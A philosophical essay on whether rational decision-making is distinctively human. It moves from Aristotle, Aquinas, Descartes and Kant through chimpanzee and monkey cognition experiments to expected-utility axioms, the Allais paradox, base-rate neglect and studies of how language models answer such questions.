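# Is rational decision-making distinctively human, and could machines match or exceed it?

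## What it means to say that reason sets humans apart

The idea that humans are rational animals goes back to Aristotle in the fourth century BC, and for much of the history of Western philosophy it was the textbook definition of a human being. Plants live and grow, and animals also perceive. Humans do all of this and can also ask what is true and what they ought to do, then act on the answer. This last ability is rational decision-making, which means deciding what to do based on reasons rather than habit or impulse.

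Two current arguments depend on the definition. The first is about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians (the rule of distinction) and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated (the rule of proportionality). Many opponents of these weapons hold that weighing lives in this way takes human judgement, so decisions to kill must stay with humans. The second argument is about superintelligence, a system that would far exceed the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. The argument is that if only humans can reason, no machine could ever be our intellectual superior.

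Either argument is hard to assess partly because "rational" covers several abilities, and a creature or a system might have some without the others. Economists usually mean instrumental rationality, which is choosing effective means to ends one already has, together with making choices that don't contradict one another. Psychologists who study belief add calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Philosophers tend to care more about acting for a reason, which is doing something because one takes a consideration to count in its favour, and not merely behaving in a way that fits the consideration. Someone who trips and happens to fall out of the path of a bus has done something there was good reason to do, but hasn't done it for that reason. Rationality can also mean judgement, which is deciding what matters and what to do in a particular case, including cases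 that no stated rule settles. Aristotle called excellence in this *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it.

### The classical texts

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle arrives at the claim that reason sets humans apart while asking what a good human life consists in. A good flute-player does well what flute-players do, so if human beings as such have a characteristic activity, a good life will consist in doing that well. He finds the activity by elimination. It can't be nutrition and growth, because plants have them too, or perception, because horses and oxen have it. That leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has a rational principle.

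This argument is weak as a proof. Aristotle needs human beings to have a single characteristic activity, and he supports that with little more than rhetorical questions, such as whether a human being could lack a function when carpenters, tanners, eyes, hands and feet all have one. He also assumes that the activity must be one that nothing else shares. But the argument set the terms for later discussion. In a later chapter of the same book, Aristotle divides the soul again and finds that desire, though not itself rational, shares in reason because it can listen to it, roughly as a child listens to a father. Reason in his sense therefore extends to what people want and is more than skill at working things out.

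Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, drew a distinction between understanding and reasoning that still shapes Catholic writing about AI. In an article of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect*, he describes understanding (*intellectus*) as simply grasping a truth, and reasoning (*ratio*) as moving from one thing understood to another until one arrives at a truth. He compares understanding to rest and reasoning to movement. In his account, a person must reason from first principles, which are grasped without argument, and returns to them to check what he or she has found. Because the same nature accounts for a thing's moving to a place and its resting there, Aquinas concludes that reason and intellect are a single power with two ways of working.

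Aquinas, one of the main sources for the tradition of defining humans as rational animals, ranked the human mind below that of angels. He called humans rational because they have to reason step by step to reach truths, whereas angels see truths all at once. He held that angelic and human knowledge belong to the same genus and are related as the perfect to the imperfect.

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagines an automaton that looks like a human and offers two tests that would show it was not a person. The first is whether it can hold a conversation. A machine might respond to touch with words, asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But it could never arrange words in enough different ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human can. The second test is whether it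 can act well across many kinds of tasks. A machine might do some things as well as any of us, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. Descartes held that a mechanism needs a particular arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a universal instrument that serves in every sort of situation.

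Descartes calls it "morally" impossible for a machine to have enough arrangements to match human reason, which in the idiom of his time means impossible for all practical purposes. He does not claim to have shown that such a machine is a contradiction. His position therefore rests on an estimate of how much a mechanism could ever contain, and that estimate could be wrong.

Immanuel Kant's version asks the least of actual human beings. Kant, in *Anthropology from a pragmatic point of view* (1798), a book that came out of lectures he had given since 1772, is concerned with what the human being makes of himself, or can and should make of himself. McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, takes as his epigraph a line in which Kant describes the human being as an animal with the capacity for reason, *animal rationabile*, who can make himself into a rational animal, *animal rationale*. On McLear's reading,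 Kant's human is not so much a rational being as one that is able to achieve rationality in its various acts. (The achievement, for Kant, has to do with acting from principles.)

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, continues the same tradition. It adopts Aquinas's distinction between *intellectus*, the intuitive grasp of truth that comes before argument and grounds it, and *ratio*, the discursive, analytical process that leads to judgement. A footnote cites Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as a modern parallel, but the parallel is only partial, because Kahneman blames fast, intuitive thinking for many of our mistakes, whereas *intellectus* is by definition a grasp of something true.

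The Vatican then widens the term "rational" to cover all the capacities of the person, including willing, loving, choosing and desiring, and the bodily functions that go with them. It contrasts this with the "functional" idea of intelligence it finds in AI research, where a system counts as intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, no matter how. Its example is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think".

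If we broaden "rational" to include loving and having a body, then a machine without a body fails to be rational more or less by definition, and we learn little about what it could do. A system might lack everything the broader definition adds and still be able to plan a military campaign or run a research programme.

### Capacity and performance

The claim that humans are rational animals is about the capacity to reason at all, not about how well someone reasons on a given occasion. People who gamble away the rent or believe flattering nonsense therefore don't refute it. McLear opens his paper with this distinction. He writes that a person may act rationally at some points in life and not at others, while the capacity to do so more plausibly belongs to the normal maturation of a human being. The Vatican likewise describes the capacity as intrinsic to human nature "whether exercised well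 or poorly".

Aristotle had already considered the hard case of a person who knows what is best and does something else. He argues that such a person still has the rational principle, which still directs him toward the right action, and we even praise it in him. But another part of him pulls against it, much as a paralysed limb goes left when its owner means to move it right. Elsewhere he observes that someone can have a good state of mind while asleep and produce nothing by it. He makes the same point by comparing musicians, since a good lyre-player does the same kind of thing as any other lyre-player, only better, and even a bad one is playing the lyre.

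One can even argue that foolish choices are evidence of the capacity to reason. Calling a choice foolish implies that the chooser had reasons available and missed or ignored them. A stone that rolls into a river has not chosen foolishly, because it cannot understand reasons. Aristotle comes close to this argument when he cites advice, reproof and exhortation as signs that desire can respond to reason.

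"Capacity" can mean the potential to learn something or an ability already learned. A newborn in Paris can speak French in the sense that she could learn it, while her sleeping father can speak it in the sense that he has learned it and will do so when he wakes. Kant's line about the animal that can make itself rational most naturally refers to the newborn's kind of capacity, whereas Aristotle says boys are not yet capable of the activity that makes a life happy. Anyone who claims that all humans and nothing else have a capacity needs to say which kind they mean, because the looser kind includes infants and may include other things too.

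Good performance doesn't prove that the capacity is there, just as bad performance doesn't prove that it is missing. A student who has memorised the answer key can get full marks on an algebra test without knowing any algebra. The natural remedy is to change the questions. Descartes's tests do this by varying the conversation and the task widely enough that anything without understanding will eventually fail. He thought that performance over a wide enough range was good evidence of what lay behind it. The Vatican disagrees, adding in another footnote that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely functional. No behaviour could then count against the Vatican's position. The position may still be true, but its support has to come from an account of what thinking is rather than from what machines do or fail to do.

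Philosophers disagree about what sort of capacity reason is. McLear describes two kinds of theory. On "additive" theories, humans perceive and desire as other animals do, and reason is a further capacity that monitors and regulates perception and desire. On "transformative" theories, which McLear finds in Herder, Hegel and the contemporary philosopher Matthew Boyle, reason is the way in which humans have all their powers, so a person and an ape looking at the same fruit do not, strictly, perceive it in the same sense of the word. McLear thinks Kant's view lies between these. On his reading, reason changes the conditions under which our senses and desires operate, and what they contain, without making them different in kind. The main difference reason makes, for Kant, is rational control over attention.

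This distinction affects whether machines could have reason like ours. The Vatican seems to take the transformative view, since it holds that intellectual understanding "shapes and permeates" all human activity. If that is right, nobody could reproduce human reason in something with no body or desires; whatever they built would be a different thing, however well it performed. If reason is instead an addition, it might be possible to build it separately. Even on the transformative view, though, the fact that human reason is intertwined with human perception and desire doesn't show that nothing else could be rational in its own way.

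### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that reason sets humans apart may mean that only humans can reason, or that nothing anyone builds could. Or they may mean that reason confers a special standing or authority, so that those who have it deserve a certain treatment or ought to be the ones who decide. In conversation people tend to make these claims together, but they are logically independent.

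Suppose the capacity in question is the skill of bringing ships through a difficult channel into a harbour town.

- In one version of the story only the townspeople can do it, engineers could build a device that does it but haven't yet, and the skill gives nobody any right to command a ship. Here the capacity is exclusive to one group, and the other two claims are false.
- In another, the people of the next village can do it too, no device ever could, and command still doesn't go with the skill. Only the claim about what one can build is true.
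- In the last, the villagers can do it and so can a device already in service, and by custom command of the ship belongs to whoever has the skill. Only the claim about authority is true, and the device has as good a title to command as anyone.

That last case should worry anyone who bases human authority on reason alone. If reason confers authority and a machine turns out to have reason, the argument meant to keep humans in charge also supports giving the machine authority.

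(One caveat. If "only humans have it" means that nothing else *could ever* have it, then it does entail that nobody could build a machine that has it. The claims are independent only when the first is about what exists.)

Kant, for example, bases his view of how people may treat animals directly on his view of what animals' minds can do. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* draws on his lectures on ethics, where he considers a man who has his dog shot once it is no longer useful. Kant holds that the man breaches no duty to the dog, because the dog is incapable of judgement, but that he damages the kindly qualities in himself that he owes to other people. In the *Anthropology*, Kant similarly claims that being able to represent himself as "I" raises a human being infinitely above every other living thing on earth and makes him a person, with a rank and dignity that mere things lack.

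Later Kantians have had to separate the claim that animals lack reason from the claim that we have duties only to rational beings. The paper *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* begins from a familiar refutation of Kant: animals are not rational; if Kantian ethics is correct, we have no duties to anything non-rational; we plainly do have duties to animals; so Kantian ethics is not correct. A Kantian can avoid the conclusion by rejecting any one of the premises. Christine Korsgaard, probably the best-known Kantian to write on animals, still accepts that animals lack reason but denies that this leaves us without duties to them. The paper instead keeps the link between reason and moral standing and argues that some animals are rational, a claim that has to be tested partly by animal experiments. Serious philosophers can hold either claim without the other, which is fairly good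 evidence that the two are separate.

"Standing or authority" combines two different things. A baby has full moral standing but no authority, and a hospital can let software set its rota without supposing that it owes the software any consideration. The Vatican separates the two more carefully than Kant does. On its account, human worth comes from being made in the image of God, not from skills or achievements, and belongs equally to an unborn child and to someone who is unconscious. A machine that outperformed everyone would therefore not diminish it. The Vatican bases authority on a separate claim. It holds that only human beings are moral agents who can answer for a decision, so ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI should lie with people. One could accept the Vatican's view of worth and reject its view of authority, or the reverse.

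### Matching human reason and exceeding it

Asking whether a machine could match human reason might mean asking whether it could have the same kind of capacity that people have, or whether it could do as well as people at the tasks they use reason for. Exceeding human reason usually means doing better at those tasks, which a system could do without having the capacity. Descartes accepted that this was possible for individual tasks. The Vatican also accepts this, and names data analysis, image recognition and medical diagnosis as areas where AI can supplement or even supersede what humans do.

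Superintelligence is a matter of performance, so someone can consistently hold that no machine thinks and still expect machines to plan and argue better than every person alive. That view offers little comfort, because being out-planned has the same consequences whether or not the planner understands anything. Such machines would be a bigger problem for Descartes, who predicted that a machine would always fail somewhere that ordinary people succeed. If a system did better than people nearly everywhere, his prediction would be hard to defend.

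A mind might exceed ours by reasoning as we do, but with longer chains of argument and fewer mistakes. Or, like Aquinas's angels, it might see at once what we have to work out. A patient person could check a long argument one step at a time, but immediate insight would have no steps to check, so people could judge it only by its record of being right.

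## What other animals can do

Whether other animals are rational depends on what "rational" means. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings. Economists call an animal rational if its choices are consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Biologists call it rational if its behaviour serves its fitness, roughly its success in surviving and leaving descendants. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that the animal reached its belief or choice by reasoning.

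An animal can be rational in one of these senses and not in another. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, describes their example of animals that sometimes choose an option with less food to find out whether their surroundings have changed. The animals can seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which breaks the economist's rule of consistency, but the sampling benefits them. Conversely, a bird that always chose the reddest berry would be consistent, but it would soon die if the reddest berries were poisonous. Neither consistency nor fitness requires thinking. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* gives the example of an amoeba following chemical signals toward food, which is rational "in some sense", though nobody supposes that the amoeba reasons.

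The claim that only humans reason therefore has to be about the third meaning. This is hard to test because an animal can't tell us how it arrived at a choice. Experimenters look for tasks where an animal that reasons would act differently from one that follows a simpler habit. The results are weaker evidence of reasoning if they could also be explained by a simpler habit that the experiment didn't rule out.

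### Working out where the food is

Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, gave thirty apes (twelve chimpanzees, eight gorillas, six orangutans and four bonobos) a choice between two cups, one of which held food. The experimenter either let them look inside a cup or shook it, which made any food inside rattle. The apes chose correctly when they saw or heard the food. As a group, they also chose correctly when the experimenter showed or shook only the empty cup. Logicians call this pattern of inference a disjunctive syllogism: the food is in A or B, it isn't in A, so it's in B. Nine of the thirty apes individually beat chance with both sight and sound.

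Call ran control tests for three explanations of the apes' choices that don't involve a syllogism: they like noisy cups, they dislike cups that make no noise when shaken, or they learned during the study that a rattle meant food. The tests supported none of them, and Call concluded that the apes understood that the food caused the noise. Those controls don't cover the visual trials, though. An ape that sees an empty cup might simply avoid it and take whatever is left, without thinking about what the other cup contains.

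Testing whether apes have expectations about where food is or merely avoid empty cups takes more than two cups. With three, an ape that avoids an empty one still has two to choose between. *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses* (2022) reports two experiments of this kind. In the second, the strength of the apes' preference for a cup that had been behind a barrier during baiting depended on what had been in a different cup, which was no longer available. Merely avoiding empty cups wouldn't produce that pattern, so the apes seem to have had expectations about where the food was.

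It is also unclear whether the apes ever thought "A or B" at all. An ape might settle on one cup from the start, as if it knew the answer, and change only when something contradicts it. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested this by letting chimpanzees pick one of two cups, then keep their choice or swap it for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they hadn't been able to see the baiting. The effect also appeared when all the baiting was out of sight and only the number of hiding places varied. When the experimenters then gave them information about the cup they hadn't chosen, the chimpanzees changed their choices accordingly.

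Jones and Call conclude that solving a disjunctive syllogism doesn't require language. However, their wagering result has its own simpler explanation. A chimpanzee can see the screen and the number of cups, so it might have learned that gambling tends to go badly when a screen is up or there are many cups. It would then be responding to the set-up rather than to its own uncertainty. Research on whether animals know what they know has faced the same problem.

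### Knowing that one has forgotten

A student who skips the exam questions she can't answer is tracking her own knowledge, which psychologists call metacognition. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two male rhesus monkeys a similar option. On each trial, a monkey saw an image and had to remember it over a delay. On two-thirds of trials, it could then take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest, it had to take the test. If a monkey declined at random, it should do no better on the tests it chose than on the ones it had to take. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, the monkeys avoided tests when their memory was poor and performed accurately when it was good.

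In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton himself explains how such results could mislead. He distinguishes private mechanisms, in which an animal consults its own memory, from public ones, in which it uses information that anyone watching could use too. His first example is a dolphin that had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for anything lower. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one, and it used this mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, or it may only have learned that tones in that range rarely lead to a reward.

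Hampton describes two other alternatives. Animals often hesitate when they don't know an answer, so they could learn to decline whenever they notice themselves hesitating. Or, if the test and the option to decline appear together, the two responses might compete. An animal with a strong urge to answer would answer, and one without that urge would tend to decline, without either assessing its own knowledge.

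The 2001 design rules out both of these, because the monkeys had to decide before they saw the test. Ruling out every outside cue is harder. Monkeys decline more often after long delays, but they could learn to decline whenever the delay is long or there was no image to remember. A distracting itch or noise could also act as a cue. Hampton's answer is to change the conditions and see whether the monkeys keep declining the right tests, since a habit tied to one cue shouldn't carry over once that cue is gone. The review reports that later experiments of this kind confirmed his result. A 2025 experiment, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, also found accurate memory judgements in six monkeys, both before and during the test, which eases the concern that the original study had only two.

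The monkeys probably have some access to their own memories, but that access could be very limited. Hampton considers one possibility, a "memory flag", where the monkey detects that a memory is present without knowing what it is a memory of. That would be enough to decide whether to take the test, but it would be much less than knowing why one believes something.

### Dropping a belief when its support fails

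*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. The magazine Nautilus describes five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, a chimpanzee got a clue about which of two containers held food and chose one, then got a clue in favour of the other container and chose again. The researchers treated seeing the food as strong evidence and hearing it rattle as weak evidence.

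*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, reports results for 15 chimpanzees in the first two experiments. They changed their minds significantly more often when the weak clue came before the strong one than when the order was reversed (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other). The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far results depart from what we would expect if the order made no difference. In a comparison like this, a value above about 3.84 passes the usual 5% threshold, so chance is a poor explanation for these results, although χ² alone doesn't show how large the difference was.

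A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue, or always stuck with its first choice, would not behave like this. But a chimpanzee that trusted its eyes more than its ears would behave this way, and it could do so by ranking clues by how compelling they were, without ever considering what they were evidence of.

The third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is more informative because it used what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without supporting any alternative. If you think it's raining because the window is wet, and then learn that someone has just washed it, you lose your reason to think it's raining but gain no reason to think it isn't. In the visual version, chimpanzees chose a location after seeing food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In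 the auditory version, they chose after hearing a rattle, and the experimenter then revealed a stone. The control trials used a fully transparent screen and a leaf, neither of which discredited the earlier evidence. Chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often when the evidence had been discredited (χ² = 16.27), and the effect's size did not differ detectably between sight and sound.

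The controls show that chimpanzees weren't switching merely because the experimenter had revealed something new. They may not rule out a variant of the empty-cup explanation, though. A chimpanzee that expected an apple and saw a stone might simply lose interest in that container and try the other one. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* reports that the researchers also compared the chimpanzees' responses with computer models of rational belief revision and found that they matched. This makes it less likely that the chimpanzees were following a crude habit, but a model can match an animal's choices without showing how the animal made them.

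Schleihauf draws a stronger conclusion, telling ScienceAlert that "reflective responsiveness to reason" means being aware of why you hold certain beliefs, and that changing one's mind when the reason fails is evidence of this ability. This is some evidence, but chimpanzees could also change their minds by reasoning without that awareness. If they understand that things inside a box cause the noise, as Call's study suggests, then a chimpanzee that sees the stone can work out that the stone made the noise, so the noise is no longer evidence of food. It would need to think only about boxes, stones and food, not about its own belief or what that belief was based on.

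Other animals have done less well on a related problem, and so have small children. In *Nonverbal Rationality*, two-year-olds, dogs and pigs watched human informants indicate where a reward was. One informant was always right and another was right only half the time. When both informants began using a new action, the subjects did not trust the unreliable one less. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* found that adults do respond selectively to unreliability, and it cites evidence that children of four or five can respond to undermining defeaters in what people tell them. The tasks differ too much to support a ranking of species. But if failing this kind of test showed that a creature couldn't reason in any sense, we would have to conclude the same about human two-year-olds.

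### Is it the same capacity?

Some philosophers would reply that even an ape that infers where the food is lacks the capacity that humans have. They would be relying on the transformative view, which holds that reason changes human perception and desire themselves. Boyle, whose version McLear examines, finds the idea in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, reading Aristotle as saying that being an animal is something different in each species. John McDowell defended the view influentially in the 1990s. James Conant holds that even if an animal's sense organs were physiologically indistinguishable from ours, what it is for that animal to perceive might still be radically different.

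Defenders of this view often claim Kant's support, which McLear disputes. He separates the view into three claims. The first is that reason isn't simply added to a set of independent animal capacities. The second is that a rational animal's other essential capacities are themselves rational, or depend on reason for being the capacities they are. The third is that having reason affects when those other capacities operate and what they contain. McLear thinks one can accept the first and third claims without the second, and that Kant does. He agrees that Kant puts humans and other animals in one genus as separate species, and that Kant warns against assuming that what is true of a species is true of its whole genus, but he doubts that this commits Kant to the second claim. He notes that Aristotle may not support the view either, since Aristotle sometimes treats what distinguishes a species as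 a quality added to the genus, which need not change its animal capacities.

If the second claim is true, no experiment could show that a chimpanzee has the human capacity, because even the chimpanzee's seeing and wanting would be of another kind. But this defends human uniqueness in much the same way as saying that bat flight is unique because birds, which also fly, don't have bat wings. On McLear's more moderate view, a person and an ape can see the same fruit in the same sense of "see", and we can reasonably ask how much of what the person does next the ape can do too.

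### Giving reasons to one another

No animal in these experiments gives another animal a reason. The closest case is another experiment in the 2026 abstract, in which 22 chimpanzees chose one of two locations and then watched a competitor choose the other. They could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when they couldn't see that evidence themselves. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true. The result is only just statistically significant (p = .043), so it needs repeating. If it holds up, chimpanzees can treat another's choice as a sign of what the other knows. But the competitor wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and the chimpanzee had no way to ask what the competitor had seen.

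People can ask each other for reasons. Someone who thinks the food is in the left-hand box can explain that the box rattled, and someone else can object that stones rattle too. This exchange requires explicit argument, in which people put their premises into words so that others can examine them. It also requires shared standards for what counts as a good reason. People can debate these standards too, as when scientists argue about whether a control was adequate. The exchange also makes people answerable to others for what they believe and do, so "I just felt like it" may be an unacceptable answer even when it is true.

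Apes can apparently rule out one cup and infer, without language, that the food is in the other. Descartes's claim that animals' lack of speech proves they have no reason at all therefore now looks too strong. Language seems to matter more for helping others judge an inference than for making one. A chimpanzee may stop treating a box's rattle as a sign of food once it sees that a stone made the noise, but no one has shown that it can warn another chimpanzee that rattles are poor evidence, or defend its choice of box when the other disagrees.

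## Consistent choice and well-calibrated belief in people and machines

Economists and statisticians have written down exact standards for good choices and good beliefs that anyone can apply to a person or a machine. People often do badly by these standards. Lowe (2000), in *Human rationality and artificial intelligence*, described two challenges to the idea that only humans are rational. Some AI researchers claimed that suitably programmed computers literally think and reason, while some psychologists doubted whether people think rationally. He found it strange that we might soon consider machines more rational than their makers.

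Most recent tests of rationality in machines have used large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. How they compare with people depends on whether the test measures preferences, which only have to be consistent with one another, or beliefs, which have to fit the evidence.

### The rules of consistent choice

The usual standard for preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It applies to lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Below, A ≽ B means that the chooser finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they strictly prefer A, and A ~ B means that they are indifferent. The expression *p*A + (1 − *p*)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise gives C. There are four axioms:

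- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some probability *p* between 0 and 1, the chooser is indifferent between having B for certain and gambling on A or C. In symbols, B ~ *p*A + (1 − *p*)C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change which is better. For any C and any *p* above 0, A ≽ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.

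Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey all four axioms, we can assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

The utilities come from the person's own preferences, so they don't have to be proportional to money. Two people can both obey the axioms and still choose differently between 5 dollars for certain and a 10% chance of 100 dollars. Someone who values every dollar equally takes the gamble, which is worth 10 dollars on average. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money takes the 5 dollars, because √5 is about 2.2 and 10% of √100 is 1.

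The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens, and would pay a dollar to swap a ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Cairo. She pays a dollar to swap it for Berlin, another to swap Berlin for Athens, and a third to swap Athens for Cairo. She now has the ticket she started with and is three dollars poorer.

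She could avoid this by noticing where the swaps lead and refusing the first one. Returning to an earlier choice can also be sensible if circumstances may have changed, as it can be for the animals that sample poorer food sources. But if nothing has changed, her preferences don't settle which ticket she should want, which is a problem even if no one exploits it.

People break the independence axiom more readily. The economist Maurice Allais showed how in 1953 with two choices, which are easiest to compare if we imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

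| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2B | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They then choose 2B over 2A, because a 10% chance is hardly worse than an 11% chance and 5 million is a lot more than 1 million. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function allows both. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

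*u*(1m) > 0.89*u*(1m) + 0.10*u*(5m) + 0.01*u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89*u*(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(1m) > 0.10*u*(5m) + 0.01*u*(0)

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

0.10*u*(5m) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1m) + 0.89*u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides leaves

0.10*u*(5m) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1m)

This contradicts the earlier result. In each pair in the table, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option one picks, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice. If we cover up that column, the two pairs are identical.

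One defence of the popular answers is that drawing ticket 100 feels much worse after turning down a guaranteed million. If that regret is part of the outcome, then "nothing" in 1B is a different outcome from "nothing" in 2B, and the contradiction disappears. But almost any set of choices becomes consistent if we describe the outcomes finely enough, so the axioms would then rule out very little.

### Fitting belief to evidence

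The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something given new evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it never misses a case, but 5% of healthy people test positive. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. So only 100 of the 5,095 people with positive results are ill, which is about 2%. In symbols:

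P(ill | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues put a version of this problem to 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School. Only 11 gave the right answer. The most common answer, which 27 of them gave, was 95%. Those 27 seem to have neglected the base rate, which is how common the disease was.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that errors like this come from heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but fail in predictable ways. In their best-known example, they described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge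 probability by how well each option fits the description.

Their work on preferences found similar problems. In a smaller-stakes version of the Allais choices, 61% of participants gave both popular answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a further 500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. In a second version, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's original study, 84% took the certain amount in the first version and 69% took the gamble in the second.

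People's confidence is also poorly calibrated. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to estimate unknown quantities by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the true figure. The true figure fell outside these ranges about 43% of the time, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the students had been well calibrated.

### Are people irrational, then?

The economist Herbert Simon thought no human mind could meet these standards. He wrote that our capacity for solving complex problems is "very small compared with the size of the problems" we would have to solve to be objectively rational. In his view, which he called bounded rationality, people sensibly settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

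Gerd Gigerenzer defends human reasoning by studying the environments where people use it, an approach called ecological rationality. People usually learn how common things are by counting cases rather than by reading percentages. He and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved 16% of base-rate problems when the numbers were probabilities and 46% when they were counts, as in the calculation with 100,000 people above. Much of the error therefore comes from the format, although people still got more than half of the problems wrong when they were given counts.

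Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths give the defence a mathematical form, which they call resource rationality. A person should use whichever way of thinking gives the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort it takes. A quick guess that is slightly wrong can then be better than an hour of calculation. The theory predicts that people will think harder when the stakes rise or when thinking takes less time or effort. But if we can choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour, we can make almost any mistake look optimal.

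I think these defences refute the claim that people can't reason, but they don't answer every charge of error. A doctor who tells a healthy patient that she is 95% likely to be ill has made a serious mistake, even if it was a natural one. The Allais choices need little calculation, so a shortage of time doesn't explain them well.

People can also recognise these mistakes. The statistician Leonard Savage first gave the popular answers to Allais's choices, but he saw his error and changed his mind after laying the options out as numbered tickets.

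### How language models answer the same questions

Bini and colleagues asked four families of language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) classic questions about preferences and beliefs. They classified each answer as rational, as matching the typical human mistake, or as neither.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences and were right more often on the ten questions about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus made the typical human choice on four of the preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

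Bini and colleagues conjecture that this is partly because developers train models on human ratings of their answers, which could teach them human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find the statistical truth. This fits the difference between the two kinds of question. A base-rate problem has one right answer that a model can calculate, but each of Allais's choices is acceptable on its own, so a model that gives the popular answer to both may not detect that they are inconsistent.

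The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Many newer ones can write out long reasoning before answering, which seems to help. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly on the four axioms and found that, across several families and sizes, those with reasoning switched on obeyed them more consistently.

They examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. With reasoning on, it almost always chose the gamble when the average payout was higher than the certain amount, and the certain amount otherwise. It took the stated probabilities nearly at face value and showed little loss aversion, which is the human tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. This probably explains much of its consistency. A model that calculates the average payout of each option and picks the highest can't have cyclic preferences, because if A's average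 is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is also higher than C's.

However, maximising the average payout is a stricter standard than obeying the axioms. The person who takes the certain 5 dollars would look less "rational" than Qwen3 on this measure, though neither is making a mistake.

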